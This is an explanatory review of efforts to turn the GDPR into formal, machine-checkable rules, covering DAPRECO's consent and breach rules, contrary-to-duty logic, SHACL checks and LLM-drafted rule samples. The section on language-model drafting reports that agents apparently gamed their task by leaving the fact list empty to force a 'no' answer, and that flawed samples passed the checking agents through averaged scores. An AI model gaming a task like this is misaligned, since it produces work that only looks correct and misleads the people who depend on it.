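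But "GiveConsent" sounds like an act, and the project's own translation program describes it as an action that the data subject performs. Someone entering a log of timed clicks would naturally read it that way. The defence works only if everyone who supplies facts enters consent as a continuing state, and the rules include no instruction to do so. The timing objection therefore depends largely on the lack of documentation. The rules work if the predicate is read as a state, which is plausible, but they fail under the more natural reading.

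Later work at ETH treats consent as something that lasts, but keeps the acts separate. Basin, Hublet and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanizing Privacy by Design*, repeat the criticism that earlier work made errors about the order of events. In their own example, using w's data for purpose q requires:

(¬RevokeConsent(w, q)) SINCE GiveConsent(w, q)

This means that w gave consent at some point and has not revoked it since. It gives the right answer for the newsletter with or without the withdrawal on Wednesday. It would be too strict as a rule for all of Article 6, because it ignores the other legal grounds, but Basin and colleagues offer it only as an adapted example.

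Degelo's master's thesis at ETH, *Refinement of Legal Specifications in the Lex Programming Language* (2025), separates the two ideas more clearly. Lex is a language for writing legal rules that a program can enforce. In Degelo's example, from the EU's rules on marketing emails, a general rule refers only to "marketing consent". A separate definition for a particular system specifies that this consent exists if the person has given it and not withdrawn it since. DAPRECO could do much the same with a constitutive rule, and the rules for Articles 6 and 7 could then share one definition of valid consent.

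The Lex software can check whether a set of rules is enforceable but, as Degelo acknowledges, not whether the rules capture what the law means. People, probably legal experts, still have to evaluate that carefully.

### Rules drafted by language models

Large language models can draft rules much faster than Robaldo could, but somebody still has to check them. Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, built a system for drafting and checking rules. It produces separate samples rather than one set of rules for the whole GDPR. Each sample has a short story that ends in a yes/no legal question, a list of facts from the story, and a "rule tree" of conditions and exceptions for answering the question.

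The process has several stages:

1. A drafting agent, which is a language model with a set task, writes the story, the facts and the rule tree for a given article.
2. An ordinary program applies the tree to the facts and computes the answer. It treats any fact not on the list as not established, and an exception overrides the conditions.
3. Four other agents check the realism of the story, the form of the rule tree, the logic and the law. Each gives a score from 0 to 100 and written feedback.
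4. The drafting agent uses the feedback to try again until the average score passes a threshold of 70.
5. People review the samples that pass.

The system produced 400 samples this way. Six annotators with experience in AI and legal reasoning selected 120 that seemed clear and sorted them into good and bad cases. A legal expert then reviewed the results.

The system did best where the law sets definite conditions. Article 20, for example, gives people the right to receive certain data in a machine-readable format and take it to another service. In one sample, a customer leaving a fitness app asks for her data, and the company offers only screenshots or PDF summaries. The rule tree correctly shows that she has the right. Its conditions concern the request, the data, the legal ground and automated processing, so the company's refusal doesn't affect whether she has it.

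It had trouble with several other kinds of provision:

- **Absolute rights.** The rules sometimes weighed a right against other interests where the law allows no such balancing.
- **Narrow exceptions and separate roles.** In one case, a health provider could lawfully process employees' medical data for occupational health checks. The rule treated the whole programme as one activity, so it also let the employer's HR department use details such as anxiety scores for staffing.
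- **Omissions.** The system often failed to record that somebody had not done something required, which can hide a violation, as in the cloud company example.
- **Procedural safeguards.** One rule made proof of identity a condition of having the right to data portability. A company may need to check identity before it sends the data, but the person has the right already.
- **Lists of disclosures and duties that depend on risk.** These did not fit well into simple conditions and exceptions.

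Some errors were in the facts. In one story, the question was whether a company could lawfully introduce a pre-ticked consent box, but the listed facts described the old design, with an unticked box. In other cases, the agents seem to have gamed the task. When the expected answer was "no", an agent could leave the list of facts empty, so that the program had nothing to derive "yes" from.

Many of the faulty rules were well formed and internally consistent, and the checking agents had passed them. The scoring system may be part of the reason, because a sample that scores 100 for the story, form and logic but 0 for the law averages 75, which is enough to pass. A separate minimum score for the law would prevent this, but the legal agent would still have to detect the mistake.

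Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many of the 120 cases were good, so there is no error rate to compare with DAPRECO or with newer models, which may make fewer of these mistakes. Any rate would also be hard to generalise, because the annotators had picked the clearer cases. Each annotator reviewed different samples, so Nguyen and colleagues couldn't measure how often two annotators would agree.

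The legal expert joined only after the agents and annotators had filtered the samples. In *LLM-assisted Extraction of Regulatory Requirements*, Abualhaija, Ceci and colleagues (2025) involved lawyers earlier and worked closely with them to extract the GDPR's requirements for software. Involving lawyers early could help settle what terms such as "consent" mean in a set of rules like DAPRECO before anyone copies them into hundreds of formulas.

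## Using the rules to check compliance

Even with a perfect set of rules, somebody has to enter the facts (including what was not done), decide what vague words such as "clear" and "reasonable" require, and choose an interpretation where courts disagree. A program then has to apply the rules to the facts. In 2020, Robaldo and colleagues left that program, and most of the missing definitions, to future work.

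### What counts as clear

Article 12 of the GDPR requires controllers to inform people in a concise and intelligible form, using clear and plain language. The DAPRECO rules represent all these qualities by one predicate, "clearness", and do not specify when it is true. If a bank's lawyer enters that the bank's privacy notice is clear, a program can conclude that the bank has met this duty. This checks formal compliance, but it relies on the lawyer to judge whether the notice is clear.

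Checking substantive compliance would take more constitutive rules. For example, a code of conduct for children's apps might count a notice as clear if it fits on one screen and a ten-year-old can read it. The GDPR expects controllers to write their own data protection policies, trade associations to draw up codes of conduct, and the European Data Protection Board to issue guidelines. But many of these documents did not yet exist when Robaldo and colleagues wrote their rules, and the requirements differ between fields such as finance and health.

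They planned to use online questionnaires to ask lawyers, data protection officers, security managers and others about proposed links between legal terms and concrete requirements. A link would become "acceptable" once a reasonably large group of experts supported it. They did not want to call such a link universally valid, because a court could still reject it.

### A security test under three rulings

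The cloud company example took it for granted that an unauthorised access counts as a data breach. Lawyers could dispute this, so Robaldo and colleagues add a condition to the rule:

(R(e) ∧ access′(e, k, z) ∧ unauthorised(e) ∧ assumption(e), DataBreach(e, z)) ∈ C

Here e is the act in which k gains access to the personal data z, and assumption(e) means that e may be assumed to count as a breach. They treat the assumption as true unless a rule denies it. To show how the rules handle disagreement, they invented three rulings and attributed them to courts in Italy, Spain and France:

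- **Italy:** An unauthorised access counts as a data breach. The rule derives assumption(e).
- **Spain:** An unauthorised access is not enough. There must also be a breach of security and a causal connection between the two. The rule derives ¬assumption(e).
- **France:** An unauthorised access counts as a breach unless it is part of a security test. One rule derives assumption(e) if no exception applies, and another derives an exception for security tests.

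Suppose the cloud company tests the security of the system that holds the shop's customer records. It detects that a tester has got into the records without authorisation, and it does not tell the shop. Under the Italian ruling, the company has violated Article 33(2). It should have told the shop, although the notice could simply have explained that the access was deliberate and under control. Under the Spanish ruling, there was no breach and therefore no duty to report one. The French ruling is supposed to give the same result as the Spanish one, because it exempts security tests. The printed French rules do something else:

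1. The access was part of a security test, so the second rule derives the exception.
2. The exception blocks the first rule, which therefore does not derive assumption(e).
3. No rule derives ¬assumption(e), so the assumption remains true by default.
4. The access counts as a data breach, and the company has violated Article 33(2).

The problem is that blocking a reason to believe something is different from denying it. A program could avoid this result by ignoring the default and requiring a rule to derive assumption(e), as a literal reading of the printed formula suggests. But then unauthorised access would never count as a breach in a country where no court had ruled on the question.

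| Ruling | Intended verdict | Assumption true by default | Assumption must be derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Spain | No violation | No violation | No violation |
| France | No violation | Violation | No violation |
| No ruling | Violation | Violation | No violation |

Two small changes would give the intended verdict in every row. The condition assumption(e) could become naf(¬assumption(e)), which puts the default into the formula. The French rules could also derive ¬assumption(e) whenever the access is part of a security test.

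The Spanish rule gives the right verdict here, but it would give the wrong one in a more serious case. If a thief broke through the company's defences and copied the records, all three of the Spanish court's requirements would be met. The rule would still deny the assumption, because it does so for every unauthorised access. Robaldo and colleagues acknowledge that they simplified this ruling, but a real check using the simplified rule would miss a violation.

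The three interpretations can't all apply at once, since the Italian rule derives the assumption and the Spanish rule denies it. LegalRuleML has a tag that marks them as alternatives, but the user has to choose one before the check starts, and in this case the choice determines the verdict. Other words in Article 33(2) raise the same problem. For example, if a friend mentions a breach to the company in conversation, authorities may disagree about whether the company is "aware" of it.

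### Relying on a security standard

Robaldo and colleagues use the same rule to link the GDPR to ISO/IEC 27018:2014, a security standard for cloud companies that process personal data. Under control A9.1, such a company should promptly notify the relevant customer of any unauthorised access to the data. They claim that complying with A9.1 entails complying with Article 33(2). If so, a company could use the standard to claim a presumption of compliance, as the project originally planned.

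Several short rules form the link. Under these rules, the standard's "personally identifiable information" counts as personal data, its processors and controllers count as processors and controllers under the GDPR, and a prompt notice counts as one without undue delay. These are fairly safe assumptions. The remaining rule, from unauthorised access to data breach, runs in the wrong direction for the claim. It ensures that an event covered by A9.1 is also a breach under Article 33(2), but the claim requires every breach under Article 33(2) to be covered by A9.1.

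Suppose an employee of the cloud company accidentally wipes the only copy of the shop's customer records, and the company doesn't tell the shop. There was no unauthorised access, so A9.1 required nothing and the company has complied with it. But accidental loss or destruction is also a data breach under the GDPR, so the company has violated Article 33(2). Adding the reverse rule would not help, because not every breach involves unauthorised access.

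The rules do support the narrower claim that a prompt notice under A9.1 also satisfies Article 33(2) when the breach consists of unauthorised access. A company could reasonably rely on that, but it would need a separate procedure for lost or destroyed data.

### What is still due after a violation

To work out what the company must do once it has failed to notify the shop in time, a program needs contrary-to-duty reasoning. Makinson and van der Torre proposed a method for it in 2001, which Robaldo and colleagues explain with two rules about a cottage:

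- The cottage must not have a fence or a dog: (⊤, ¬(f ∨ d)), where ⊤ means that the rule always applies.
- If there is a dog, the owner must put up a fence and a warning sign: (d, f ∧ w).

The cottage has a dog. Both rules apply, and together they require the owner to have a fence and not to have one. The method looks for the largest sets of rules whose output is consistent with the facts:

1. The two rules together fail, because their output rules out the dog.
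2. The first rule alone fails for the same reason.
3. The second rule alone passes, because a cottage can have a dog, a fence and a sign.

The owner must therefore put up a fence and a sign. The definition that Robaldo and colleagues print leaves out the word "largest", but their answer depends on it. Without that word, the empty set of rules, which requires nothing, would also satisfy the definition.

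This method finds only the follow-up duties that somebody has written down. In the cloud company example, the only obligation was to notify the shop without undue delay. The facts contradict that obligation, so the method drops it, leaving the company with no obligation at all. Most lawyers would presumably want the company to tell the shop late rather than never. But the method drops whole rules, so it can't keep the duty to notify and give up only the timing. Somebody would have to add a rule requiring a processor that didn't notify in time to notify at once.

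Van der Torre later took up the same problem with a different logic. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, present LogiKEy, a framework that translates logics of obligation into higher-order logic, for which good theorem provers already exist. Users can change the logic and see how the conclusions change. One example, whose code credits Benzmüller and Parent, has four statements:

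1. Personal data must be processed lawfully.
2. If data has been processed unlawfully, the controller must erase it.
3. If data has been processed lawfully, the controller must keep it.
4. Peter's data has been processed unlawfully.

The first two statements come from the GDPR, and the third could come from a contract with a customer. In standard deontic logic, the first and third statements imply a duty to keep Peter's data, while the second and fourth imply a duty to erase it. The software found the contradiction within a few milliseconds. Since anything follows from a contradiction, it also derived an obligation to kill Mary, the other person in the example.

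Benzmüller and colleagues then tried Lennart Åqvist's system E, a logic that ties each duty to the circumstances in which it holds. The duty to keep data now applies only to lawful processing. The software confirmed that the statements were consistent and did not imply a duty to kill Mary. The printed tests for system E don't cover whether the controller must erase Peter's data, which is what a controller would most want to know. The example uses neither the DAPRECO rules nor input/output logic, so it is not evidence that a program could do the same with them.

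### How hard the reasoning is

In 2017, Sun and Robaldo studied how much computation input/output logic requires. Robaldo and colleagues report that the logic is decidable, so a program can always reach an answer, but intractable, so no known method is fast in every case. Testing satisfiability is coNP-hard, and contrary-to-duty reasoning is complete for a class called BH₂, which makes it roughly as hard as checking both that one formula can be true and that another cannot. Some rival logics are even harder to compute with, such as STIT logic, a logic of agency based on possible worlds. It is undecidable, so no program can answer every question in it.

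These results hold only for propositional logic, in which each letter stands for a whole sentence, but the DAPRECO rules have variables. If the number of people and things is finite, a program can remove the variables by copying each rule for every way of filling them in. The Setting block alone has six variables, so with 100 named items, a naive program would make 100⁶ (a trillion) copies of the rule for Article 5. Practical programs avoid most of these copies by making only the ones that the facts could trigger.

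Robaldo and colleagues expect the rules themselves to be easy to process after this step, because they are flat lists. The computation needed would then depend on the vocabulary, including PrOnto and the definitions of words like "or". They also suspect that exceptions add little difficulty. Both ideas are plausible, but they left the analysis for later, so the 2017 results don't show how long a check with all 966 rules would take.

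### Programs that check compliance

Robaldo and Adebayo (2021) took the first step towards a program a year after the DAPRECO article. In *Compliance checking in reified I/O logic via SHACL*, they translated a few rules into SHACL, a web standard for checking RDF data. RDF stores each fact as a subject, a predicate and an object. Constitutive rules become SHACL rules, which add new facts, and obligations become SHACL "shapes", which are conditions that the data must meet.

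They tested this on three invented 13-year-olds, for whom they assumed different national age limits:

| Child | Age limit | Who consented | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hans | 16 (Germany) | The holder of parental responsibility | Yes |
| Pedro | 13 (Spain) | Pedro | Yes |
| Luca | 14 (Italy) | Luca | No |

The program gave the right answers. Each SHACL rule has a number that determines when it runs, so the program first finds the age limit, then looks for an exception, and then decides whether the processing is lawful. This keeps it from settling on the default age too early. The program also takes the age limit from the child's country, whereas the DAPRECO rule used the controller's.

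The shape for Article 5 flags any processing that no rule has marked as lawful. This catches Luca's case, which the DAPRECO rules would leave undecided. But it would also flag a shop that uses an address to deliver an order under a contract, because the example has no rules for legal grounds other than consent.

A second test concerned transparency. Hans received two messages from his controller, and two courts disagreed about whether the second was clear enough. Under Robaldo and Adebayo's rules, processing is non-transparent if any court rejects a message, so the processing of Hans's data failed the test. They point out that this is too simple, because a higher court's acceptance should prevail over a lower court's rejection.

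All of this work used a small vocabulary inspired by PrOnto rather than the DAPRECO file. A larger test would probably have exposed limits in the approach. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) reports Anim, Robaldo and Wyner's finding that some norms require calculations over groups of items and reasoning about time. The type of SHACL rule used in 2021 supports neither, but SPARQL, a query language for RDF, supports both. Reasoning about time is important for checking a duty to notify somebody without undue delay.

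Compliance checking is easier to automate when it covers less of the GDPR. *Machine Understandable Policies and GDPR Compliance Checking* (Bonatti, Kirrane and colleagues, 2020) describes software from SPECIAL, an EU project that encoded consent and selected obligations instead of the whole regulation. The software represents a person's consent as the set of operations they allow, and a company's activities as the set of operations it might carry out. The company complies if the second set lies within the first.

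In an example from Bonatti and colleagues, customers of a fitness company let it analyse their biometric data to give them advice. Heart rate is a kind of biometric data and averaging is a kind of analysis, so the company may calculate a customer's average heart rate. The customers also let the company share their location with friends and keep that data for one to five years. A plan to keep it for six years would fail the check. The method works well for consent because purposes, types of data and storage periods fit into neat categories. Bonatti and colleagues still rely on lawyers for the vaguer parts of the law.

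Real evidence can also be incomplete or contradictory. *A Four-Valued Normative Intermediate Representation for ASP-Oriented Compliance Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to handle this when checking engineering designs against technical standards. It records the evidence for and against each fact separately, so a fact can have evidence on one side, both or neither. This would be useful in the cloud company case if the company's email log showed a notice to the shop and the shop's log showed nothing. With the basic DAPRECO test, somebody would have to decide which log to believe before the check.

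### When the law changes

Anyone who used the rules for long would also have to keep them up to date. Libal (2022) argues in *Do Lawyers use Automated Reasoning?* that a formal version of a law should be faithful to the text, suitable for computation, and easy to check and maintain. He thinks formats like DAPRECO's can be faithful, but that computing with them "seems challenging" and maintaining them is hard. An editor has to trace each change in the law to the formulas it affects, which is easiest when every formula corresponds closely to a piece of the text.

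DAPRECO's links between paragraphs and rules help editors update the rules when the law changes. If the EU changed the default age of consent from 16 to 15, an editor could follow the link from Article 8(1) and change one number. Other amendments would require more changes. If the EU amended Article 33(2) to require notice within 24 hours, the editor would have to rewrite the obligation and its companion rule, and then reconsider the link to the ISO standard, because a notice that counts as "prompt" might still take two days.

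The old rule would have to stay in the file too, because it would still apply to breaches from before the change. The DAPRECO rules already include times, but the only general limit on them is the GDPR's start date in 2018. The editor would need to give the old version an end date and the new version a start date.

Court rulings and official guidelines can change the meaning of a rule even when the text of the GDPR stays the same. Robaldo and colleagues therefore want the knowledge base to record interpretations over time, including rulings that confirm a default, like the Italian one. They describe it as a "living entity" that could be correct only for short periods, even with regular updates.
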